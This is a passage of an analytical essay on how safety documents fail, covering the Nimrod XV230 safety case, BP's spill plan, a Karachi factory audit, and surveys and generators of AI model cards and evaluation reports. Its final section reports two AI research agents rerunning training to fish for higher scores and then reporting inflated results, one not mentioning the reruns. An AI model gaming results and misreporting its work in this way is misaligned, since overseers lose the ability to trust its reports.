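| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about every two weeks by 2006 |

At the leak rate given in the safety case, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would have one leak in a century. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, could probably have corrected several of these errors in an afternoon. But BAE and the project team had not involved them, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

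Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. For many of these, it had offered only a vague recommendation for further work. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave recalled in 2017 that the final approval came during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

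The project team then had to grade the hazards BAE had left open, and it classed H73 as "tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He admitted that the grade should have been higher, according to a press report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

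### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that a shared assumption had fatally undermined the safety case: that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe will treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. They have little reason to walk around the aircraft looking for a fire extinguisher that the file lists, or to ask a mechanic how often the couplings leak.

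The assumption was also weak statistically. Suppose the design gave the fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire of this kind each year. It would still have about a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55).

The dangerous combination was also much newer than the aircraft. The original manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added the air-conditioning pack that kept the duct hot in flight, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for refueling in the air. By the 2004 handover, Nimrods had flown for thirty years but with all three for only about 15, and the air force had recently been using them more heavily.

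There had also been warnings. Crews had seen fuel escape from a valve during refueling and re-enter the fuselage farther aft. In November 2004, a duct supplying the air-conditioning pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said this incident should have been a "wake up call".

Cost-cutting and reorganization probably made careful work harder. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes constant reorganization and a target to cut the military support organization's costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006.

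In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologized unreservedly. Haddon-Cave's review was harsher and alleged deliberate concealment, a claim no court tested. The review had no statutory powers, and Haddon-Cave worked in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the review's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about his independence.

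### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, which was about the aircraft it was meant to cover, parts of BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico seem to have been about a different place.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 crew members and started an enormous oil spill, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), then less than a year old, bears the copyright mark of an outside firm, The Response Group. The federal government had approved the plan before BP drilled the well, the Portland Press Herald reported.

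After the explosion, Associated Press journalists reviewed BP's 582-page spill response plan for the Gulf. Their analysis, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, found that the plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. The plan also named as a national wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005, and gave wrong phone numbers for several other specialists. A web address for emergency equipment led to a Japanese entertainment site. Other oil companies' plans had similar mistakes because their writers had pasted in text from older Arctic plans.

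Copying a spill plan is not always careless, since crews may well use the same methods to contain oil in two different seas, and a proven procedure is better than a new one written to look original. Mentioning walruses also did no harm in itself, and nothing in the plan caused the explosion. The walruses are mainly useful as evidence about the plan's readers, much as a deliberately planted error would be. For almost a year, it seems that nobody with the power to reject the plan noticed them. An official may have seen them and thought them too trivial to mention, but the dead expert and wrong phone numbers on the contact list suggest that nobody had tried calling the people on it.

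The worst fault in BP's spill response plan was that it didn't cover the kind of accident BP later had. PEER, a watchdog group for public employees, complained in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan had no information about coping with a deep-water blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well far below the surface. Clarke, who coined the term "fantasy documents", had described spill plans of this kind a decade earlier.

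If BP wrote the plan today, a language model would probably catch the mistaken reference to walruses. Correcting it would make the plan look more trustworthy, but the plan would still contain nothing about a blowout.

### The certificate in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that made jeans for export, killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

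Several organizations had a part in certifying the factory. Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit, wrote the standard, and a related body accredited the certifiers. RINA, an Italian company accredited by that body, issued the certificate. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group, said a RINA subcontractor in Pakistan had done the audit. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported that Social Accountability International got much of its funding from corporations.

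Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail* quotes a statement from RINA that its audit ran from June 22 to July 5 and included ten days on site. The auditors recorded that the factory had enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets. But Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the campaigners that the extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came.

RINA argued that conditions at the time of the fire seemed to differ substantially from those at the audit two months earlier. If Ahmed is right, this could be true, and the auditors could have accurately described a factory that managers had prepared for them. This explanation is more plausible for extinguishers and locked doors than for barred windows, which are harder to change for a visit. RINA said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check what the auditors wrote about the exits.

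The factory owners could also answer that the fire was arson. A Pakistani investigation team concluded that it was a planned attack, according to Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, and in 2020 a court sentenced two men to death for arson. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objected that the verdict ignored the wider failures in the industry. A factory needs usable exits even when a fire is set deliberately.

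After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defense, according to a news article copied by News Sniffer. The accreditation body later revised the standard significantly, especially on fire safety. But if the extinguishers really were brought in for audits and removed afterward, stricter requirements would not have been enough without surprise visits.

### What auditors ask firms to fix

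Most safety audits are not followed by a disaster. Ben Hutchinson, a safety manager and doctoral researcher at Griffith University in Australia, worked with Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae to study what routine safety audits achieve. Rae had earlier written about probative blindness.

*Audit masquerade* examined corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell a firm to make. It argued that audits provide reassurance rather than fix serious safety problems, because so many of the actions deal with documents. Suppose an auditor finds an unsigned inspection form for a crane. The firm can get the form signed and close the action without anyone looking at the crane. If the auditor had instead asked whether the crane's cable was frayed, the firm might have had to replace it.

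Some paperwork corrections reduce danger. A missing signature may mean that nobody inspected the crane, and a clearer procedure may change how people use it. A list of corrective actions can't show whether workers did anything differently, because it records only what the auditor requested. But a firm that wanted to know whether its audits were useful could check how many of last year's corrective actions changed a machine or the way someone worked.

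A second paper by Hutchinson and colleagues, *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looks at what investigators thought earlier audits should have done. On the podcast The Safety of Work, where both papers came up, Hutchinson described audits as full of vested power and conflicting interests. One of the hosts added that auditors find it hard to stay curious about weak signals when nothing stands out.

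Investigations can have a similar weakness. *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that recommendations after healthcare accidents tended to target individuals' behavior rather than underlying faults in the system. Telling staff to be more careful takes little effort and is easy to record as done.

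### Why offshore operators had to write safety cases

On July 6, 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators prepare a safety case for every offshore installation, and Britain made this compulsory in 1992.

Under the older approach, a company showed that it had followed the regulator's detailed rules. One problem with this, as Kelly explains in *Safety Cases* (2011), is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. A rulebook covers the hazards its writers thought of. An operator who has to argue that a particular platform is safe must work out what could go wrong there, and may discover something no official would have known to ask about. According to Haddon-Cave, Cullen saw the safety case as an aid to thinking, not an end in itself.

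Defenders credit safety cases with real gains, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits. They also note that critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson have suggested that safety cases may do harm, even apart from their cost. A fall in offshore accidents would not prove that safety cases work, because Britain also gave the industry a new safety regulator after Piper Alpha.

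Cullen later led an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, and senior rail executives told him they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. A railway inspector called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective". If safety cases help because staff work through the hazards themselves, a company loses most of the benefit by paying a consultant to write the document or having software write it.

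In 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case began, the same inquiry heard that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Even after the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He wanted the ministry to write them in-house, keep them short, give crews and mechanics a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). *MASSC* includes a worked example of a safety argument but warns against using it as a template, because the thinking behind it is what counts.

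### Allowing for hindsight

After an aircraft has burned, it is easy to see which hazard mattered most. In 2004, H73 was one of many entries in the hazard list, and nobody had identified it as the one that would kill 14 people. Baber told the inquest that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known then what it knew later.

Inquiries also start from failures, which is the weakness Hood and colleagues saw in Power's work. Haddon-Cave believed that a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases had the same kinds of fault, yet most of the aircraft, ships and vehicles they covered did not suffer a similar catastrophe. Finding such faults after a crash therefore doesn't prove that they contributed to it. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't make the other faulty safety cases acceptable either, because a poor safety case does little damage when the aircraft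 happens to be sound.

The best way to correct for hindsight is to ask what a critic could have said before the accident. Without knowing where the fire would start, a critic in 2005 could have pointed out that QinetiQ had approved reports it had not read, that 40% of the hazards were open, and that the file listed a fire suppression system that did not exist. The burst duct on XV227 is a weaker example, because engineers see many faults that never lead to a crash.

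Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident is also less certain than he made it sound. The ministry's team eventually considered H73 and judged it tolerable. A more careful team might have done better, but writing down a hazard does not guarantee that anyone will grade it correctly or pay to remove it.

### Faults that the cases share

In all three cases, people close to the danger knew things that the document left out. Mechanics at Kinloss knew about the leaks, and Ahmed said he knew when the extinguishers went up. BP's plan named outside specialists, but one was dead and the phone numbers for others were wrong.

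The people who gave approval also relied on someone else having done the checking, and each approval gave the next person a reason not to check. QinetiQ's representatives relied on BAE's presentation, and RINA relied on a subcontractor. American officials approved BP's plan even though it contained errors that a careful reader would probably have questioned.

The cases differ in how hard the faults were to find. Anyone who read the documents carefully could have found the open hazards and the walruses. Somebody had to look inside the Nimrod, or ask a person who had, to discover that its dry bay had no fire suppression system. In Karachi, even a visit may not have revealed the faults if the managers knew when the auditors were coming.

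## Surveys of what AI model cards and evaluation reports contain

Researchers who survey AI documentation record which subjects each document covers. They look at hundreds or thousands of documents, mostly about systems with no known accident, whereas accident investigators read a few closely after something has gone wrong. The researchers seldom rerun a test or ask for raw records. Their surveys can show what developers write down and what they leave out, but a field counted as filled may still contain a false or useless answer.

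### Missing, blank and copied sections

Most of the large surveys use Hugging Face, where anyone can download the cards. *What's documented in AI?* covered 32,111 cards from October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used software to identify each section by typical keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. By this method, 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

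Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and software apparently wrote 542 of those sections. Their text matched the templates of AutoNLP and AutoTrain, tools that train a model and then produce part of its card. The researchers welcomed this because the tools record carbon emissions during training, and only 97 cards covered emissions without such help.

Blank sections in model cards became a bigger problem as Hugging Face grew. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined two snapshots of the site's cards that had a section on risks.

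| | Cards up to 2022 | Cards up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a risk section | 4,546 | 64,116 |
| Had real information in it | 4,179 | 9,668 |
| Remained after removing duplicates | 322 | 2,672 |

The share of risk sections without real information rose from 8% to 85%, probably because many more developers were uploading a standard template without filling in the risk section. Duplicate sections are easier to excuse, since someone who shares a compressed copy of a model can fairly repeat the original's warnings.

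*RiskRAG* (2025) puts the total at about 450,000 cards in July 2024. So about one card in seven had a risk section, and only about six in 1,000 had risk text that was neither empty nor a duplicate. Each card counts equally in these figures, whether it describes an abandoned student experiment or a model that millions of people use.

But cards are also sparse for models that other developers have built on. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined such models on Hugging Face. It scored 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are inventories of a model's parts, that software had generated from the models' files. Basic identifying details were usually present, but model-card documentation was the least complete of the five categories, with a median score of 16.7%.

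Surveys of the most popular models find more safety information in model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models whose trained parameters are public. All but two had a card, and 75% had fields specific to safety. The researchers also searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. The number of keywords in a card depended mainly on which company made the model, and hardly at all on how often people downloaded it.

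Those safety sections often contained only a general warning, for example that the model might produce harmful content. They did not describe a test or explain when the safeguards fail. Keyword searches are poor at distinguishing such warnings from reports of real testing because both use the same words.

For the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues used a finer scale, rating 11 subjects in each of 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% included some information on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias, though it was often superficial. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's inner workings. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical subjects often falls below 50%, but interpretability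 is the only one for which the text gives a figure that low.

The share of cards that deal with safety or risk ranges from 14% to 75% across surveys, depending on which cards the researchers chose and what they counted. The surveys agree much more on what developers neglect. Developers usually describe how they built a model but are much less likely to describe how it could fail.

### Test scores without their settings

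The largest study, published by Reuel and colleagues in June 2026, covers test results rather than model cards. It reports on about 102,000 published scores from 30 organizations on 635 benchmarks. Their *Evaluation Cards* system calculates four measures from the records it collects.

The first is reproducibility, meaning whether someone else could rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the system checks for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum length of its answers. A model that reasons at length may reach that limit before answering a question it would have got right. For benchmarks that test models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, the system also checks for the software that ran the model, the test plan and the limits on the run. It flags a result if any of these settings is missing from the record.

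Reuel and colleagues grouped the scores into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. The test is lenient because it does not check for hardware or the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

However, the system checks only its database. If a developer gave the temperature in a long system card and nobody entered it in the database, the system would count it as missing. So some of the 96.5% may be results whose settings are public but hard to find. That still makes the tests harder to repeat, but it is a less serious failing than never publishing the settings.

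The database had results from both the developer and outside testers for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained only 16.6% of them. Some of this gap may come from how the results reached the database, since standard testing programs can pass their settings along automatically and outside testers may use these programs more.

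The second measure, completeness, scores each benchmark on 28 fields, which cover matters such as its purpose, data, scoring and known limitations. Reuel and colleagues drew up the fields from a review of 52 papers on AI evaluation. A filled field scores 1, a blank one scores 0, and a field with two of its four parts filled scores 0.5. The benchmark's completeness is the average over all 28 fields.

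The median was 10.7%, the score a benchmark would get if three of its 28 fields were filled. This figure probably depends heavily on how the system gets its information. Much of that information comes from the machine-written benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the others 11%. Most benchmarks had no card, so the median almost certainly falls among them. Some of these may have a thorough paper that the card-writing tool had not yet processed.

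The third measure records who reported each score. Of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, usually an outsider rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the pairs on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure offers limited reassurance because it covers only published results on named benchmarks. It leaves out safety tests that developers keep private, which outsiders can't repeat.

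Only about 900 of the AI pairs had a second party's result to compare, like the repeat chimney measurements that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. The fourth measure, comparability, flags two scores for the same test if they differ by more than 5% of the scale. Of the 181 sets of scores comparable across organizations, 94 exceeded this threshold. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

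Scores can differ like this without anybody cheating, because the testers may have used different settings and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. But nearly every record omits the settings, so a reader usually can't find out why two scores differ or which one better predicts how the model will behave in use.

### Scoring the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond before the scores became final. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

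The index shows how few companies publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests:

| Subject of the tests | Companies that publish results | Companies that publish the code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Its risks | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model had already seen some of the answers. Wan and colleagues think commercial motives explain the difference between the first two rows, because good capability scores help sell a model and publishing its risks may help someone sue the developer.

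The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the index also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Some also became stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation", whereas the 2025 edition requires developers to say which capabilities they specifically trained for. The list of companies changed as well. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index can't show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

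Mamirov and colleagues used software to score the documentation of 50 models. For each item on their list, a program searched the web for documentation, and three language models classified what it found as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. This cost less than $3 in total. Nearly half of the available points were for safety tests and severe risks such as cyberattacks. The models lost the most points on documentation of deceptive behavior, 148 of a possible 200.

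The two scoring systems disagree sharply about some companies. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last with 14%. The two teams may have looked at different xAI models, and the automated search used for the *Atlas* may have produced higher scores. The systems also weight topics differently. Wan and colleagues' index gives a third of its points for data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing, while Mamirov and colleagues' *Atlas* gives much more weight to safety tests. A completeness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which items it counts.

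Automated scoring also makes errors. A majority vote among three language models removes a mistake only if at least two of them avoid it, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with their own team on six companies. On average, the agent missed information the team had found for eight of the 100 indicators, and found information the team had missed for 13. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The agent ran on Claude 4, a model from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But if an automated scorer mistakes fluent, vaguely relevant text for a disclosure, companies can raise their scores by publishing more of it.

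### What a complete card proves

A completeness score measures how many of the expected fields in a document contain something. It doesn't measure the rigor of the testing, which depends on whether the tests had a good chance of finding a danger. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score as evidence of good evaluation, which they call "safetywashing". To discourage this, their system gives no grades or pass marks, but they admit they can't fully prevent the misreading.

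A detailed card can take very little work. For *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, which is enough time to collect what others have published about a model but far too little to test it. Machine-written benchmark cards are an even clearer example, since they seem to raise the completeness of a benchmark's documentation from around 11% to 93% without anyone changing or rerunning the benchmark. They usefully bring scattered facts together, but the tool checks those facts for accuracy and not for comprehensiveness, so a field that mentions a minor limitation and omits the main one would pass.

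A model card can have nearly every field filled in and still omit unfavorable results. In a hypothetical example, a developer creates a benchmark of 1,000 dangerous requests and tests a new model on it with six different sets of instructions. The model complies with between 80 and 120 of the requests under five of the sets, and with 20 under the sixth. The developer publishes only the sixth result, along with the temperature, the length limit, the scoring rule and the benchmark's limitations, and fills in 27 of the card's 28 fields.

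The *Evaluation Cards* system would raise no reproducibility flag and would give the benchmark a completeness score of 96%. An outsider who repeated the published test would also get about 20. The card would not show the discarded runs, because it has no field for how many versions the developer tried.

The 28th field, which might have helped, is for a link to a preregistration, a public statement made before testing of which tests the developer will run and how it will score them. In the real database, this field was blank for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out most other facts about the testing process, such as pilot runs and changes made midway. Developers rarely publish these, and the researchers feared that a form full of questions nobody could answer from public documents would go unused, as earlier ones had. Leaving them out was a sensible way to get the system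 adopted, but it means the score covers what developers already tend to publish.

An incomplete card doesn't prove that the testing was poor. A company could run excellent tests and publish almost nothing about them, perhaps for fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors. Outsiders would have no good reason to trust its model, but they couldn't conclude that it was untested.

The best argument for completeness counts is that they reveal gaps that people can then press companies to fill. The Transparency Index offers some evidence that this works. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on each indicator, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. In 2025, companies' final scores were almost ten points higher on average than their first scores,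 after the researchers had shown them where they fell short, though some of the gain came from correcting the researchers' mistakes rather than from new disclosures.

Companies can decline to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025, although the researchers had approached more companies. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that refused, and one company said its team was too busy.

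Which gaps critics press companies to fill also matters. If they demand a section on deception, a developer can either run tests for it or have a language model write a few careful paragraphs about it, and a survey that counts sections might credit both. To meet a demand for the code and prompts behind a published score, the developer has to produce something that outsiders can run.

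## Tests and early cases of machine-written safety documents

Many model cards have gaps, and a language model can fill them in minutes. Since 2024, researchers have built programs that write whole cards and have tried to measure the cards' accuracy. The results are fairly encouraging for technical facts, such as a model's type or training settings. They are much less informative about safety, because the researchers mostly checked whether a card agreed with documents the developer had already published.

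### How card generators work

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, described an early generator called CardGen. It writes a card by answering 31 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as training, uses and risks. For each question, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. The model looks at the section headings in the research paper and the README (the introductory page of a code repository) and picks the sections most likely to contain the answer.
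3. It guesses an answer from its general knowledge, and a search program finds passages in those sections that resemble the guess.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages.

The program then joins the 31 answers into a card. The third step includes a guess because an invented answer often resembles the right passage more closely than the question does. The program uses this guess only for the search.

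Newer generators need less searching because language models can read far more text at once. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a model's paper and most of its repository files, and asked for the whole card in one go. They told Gemini to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not cover a subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, used several models instead. Three small models each drafted the entry, and a larger one checked the drafts against the sources and edited them into one.

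Researchers can score the finished card by how many fields it fills, how closely it resembles an existing card, or whether the sources support its statements. People can do the scoring, but the cards can be long (CardGen's typically ran to more than 4,000 words), so language models do much of it as well as the writing.

### How accurate the cards are

Accuracy has improved quickly. In the CardGen study, people rated machine-written and human-written cards for 50 models. Cards by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated, scored higher than the human cards for completeness (5.24 against 1.92) but lower for accuracy (4.51 against 6.66). Cards by Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test, nearly matched the human cards for accuracy, with 6.56, and scored higher than GPT-3.5's for completeness.

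Toma and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini, write cards for 48 of the best-documented models on Hugging Face. To choose them, they took the 1,000 most popular of about 944,000 models and kept original models whose cards had at least 1,000 words in English, with only one from each organization. They then made a final check by hand. They removed the existing card from each repository before Gemini wrote a new one.

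Twenty-six of the 48 new cards (54%) had no factual errors. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each. In total, about 31 of more than 1,500 sections were wrong, or roughly one in 50.

In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match the file it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. About 23% were guesses. The remaining 17% were citation problems, but half of these arose because the researchers had removed or shortened files before the check, so they may not have been errors. Some mistakes started in the sources. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, the paper describes sound input with 80 channels, while the model's configuration file specifies 128. Gemini used the paper's figure, a mistake that a person in a hurry could easily have made.

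These figures come from a jury of language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each section, and OpenAI's GPT-5 settled disagreements. Gemini was therefore checking its own work, and when it passed a faulty section, that section counted as wrong only if both other models objected. The models saw only the files that each card cited, because the full set was sometimes too long. With only 48 cards, the true share of error-free cards could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%, even if the cards were a random sample of similar ones.

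The jury may have produced both false positives and false negatives. In an easier task, a similar jury looked for text that was in the wrong section of a card. It flagged 38 sections, and the researchers disagreed with it on ten. They did not check the sections it passed, so nobody knows how many misplaced passages it missed.

### What a similarity of 0.9 means

Toma and colleagues also compared each generated card with the human one. They used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the score is:

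similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here, *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the entries in *a*. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The generated cards averaged about 0.9.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that two cards can have a similarity of 0.9 and still differ a great deal. For the 26 models that had a research paper, the researchers had Gemini generate a second card without the paper. Gemini left the model's date blank in 23 of these cards, the recommendations in 20 and the ethical considerations in 18, all far higher rates than when it had every file. Yet the typical second card had a similarity of 0.91 to the first.

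Scores for individual sections were highest, at 0.88 to 0.91 on average, in sections that were mostly blank or very short in both cards, because two blanks match perfectly. They were lowest, at 0.76 to 0.80, for caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing particular data.

About a third of the sections were blank in each set of 48 cards, but the sets differed in which sections were blank.

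| Section | Human cards with a blank | Generated cards with a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| License | 14 | 25 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| How developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| How developers prepared the test data | 36 | 20 |

Gemini was better than the human authors at filling in how developers had prepared their data, which papers often describe in detail. It was worse at caveats, probably because many developers had put their warnings only in the card that the researchers removed. Leaving the section blank was right when the information was missing, since a blank is more useful to a reader than an invented warning, but somebody who knows the model still has to write that section.

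Models with no paper are therefore a poor fit for this method, and they probably include many of those that most need a card.

### Inventions and omissions in the safety sections

A language model can add material to the ethics sections even when it works from the developer's own card. Toma and colleagues built a second tool that only moves the text of an existing card into a standard template. It kept a median of 94% of the facts, though one card lost more than half. Although it was instructed to add nothing, it added or misread something in about 10% of sections. These errors were most common in the sections on ethical considerations and intended users, occurring in 15 of 48 cards for each.

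In ten cards, the tool copied the template's description of what an ethics section should contain, as if it were information about the model. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a Chinese chatbot model, the tool added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original. Toma and colleagues considered such additions vague, easy to spot and low-risk. That seems fair for a padded list of likely users, but an invented safety practice is a serious error in a safety document, however vague the wording, because someone may rely on it.

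Zhang and colleagues examined omissions on a much larger scale. They collected 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets, each with a paper, a README and a Hugging Face page. Their team of models wrote a reference card from all three sources. Ten other setups, each using a single language model, then wrote cards from the paper alone, and the researchers measured how much of the reference card each one covered:

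completeness = (fields filled in both cards) ÷ (fields filled in the reference card)

Three further models rated the quality of the text. These are some of the results for model cards:

| Model that wrote the cards | Quality, out of 5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini wrote good text but left out nearly four-fifths of the fields. The format of its answers may partly explain the gap, since it filled 56% of the fields in dataset cards. Still, the quality ratings barely reflected the omissions.

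Even the top model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, omitted 21% of the fields. It had an advantage because it had also picked the source passages for the reference cards, which therefore reflected its choices about what belonged in each field.

Zhang and colleagues also gave this model all three sources for 100 cards. Two human raters' scores changed by only about 0.02 points. The researchers concluded that the model struggled to find scattered details and that a lack of documents was not the main problem. That may be right, but the comparison used quality ratings, which had already proved a poor guide to completeness.

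The study's most useful finding for safety documents is that the three drafting models gave very similar answers on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little on the subject that all three fell back on similar placeholder text. Someone who treated agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have been reassured by the sections with the least evidence.

### A faithful card repeats what its sources leave out

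All three studies mainly measure fidelity to existing documents. This matters because a card that misquotes its sources is useless, but a faithful card can still leave out important results. Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot in English and Spanish, finds that it gives dangerous advice in Spanish, and publishes a paper with only the English results. A generator that works from the paper could produce a card with no errors. A jury would find support for every sentence, and the card would closely resemble the developer's own, which also omits the Spanish results.

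Scoring cards by their similarity to the developer's could even penalize a card for disclosing more. If a generator found a mention of the Spanish failures in a neglected file and included it, its card would be less like the developer's and might score lower.

Human-written cards are an especially poor standard for risks. Of the 2,495 that Liu and colleagues searched, only 31% mentioned weaknesses or limitations and 15% mentioned biases. They acknowledged that papers and READMEs can overstate how good a model is, and that CardGen could copy these claims into its cards. They suggested an extra step to remove or tone down overstatements, but this step could not add a failed test that the developer never mentioned.

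The obvious improvement is to let the generator read the raw test records as well as the published documents. It could then report results that the paper leaves out, provided the records are complete and the generator does not leave out the same kinds of results itself.

### Agents that report on their own experiments

AI agents have already made such selections. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents had to invent a new way to train a language model and write up the results. One used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen.

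Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and excluded the part that came from reruns. Both agents reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so the repeats gave them more chances to get a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

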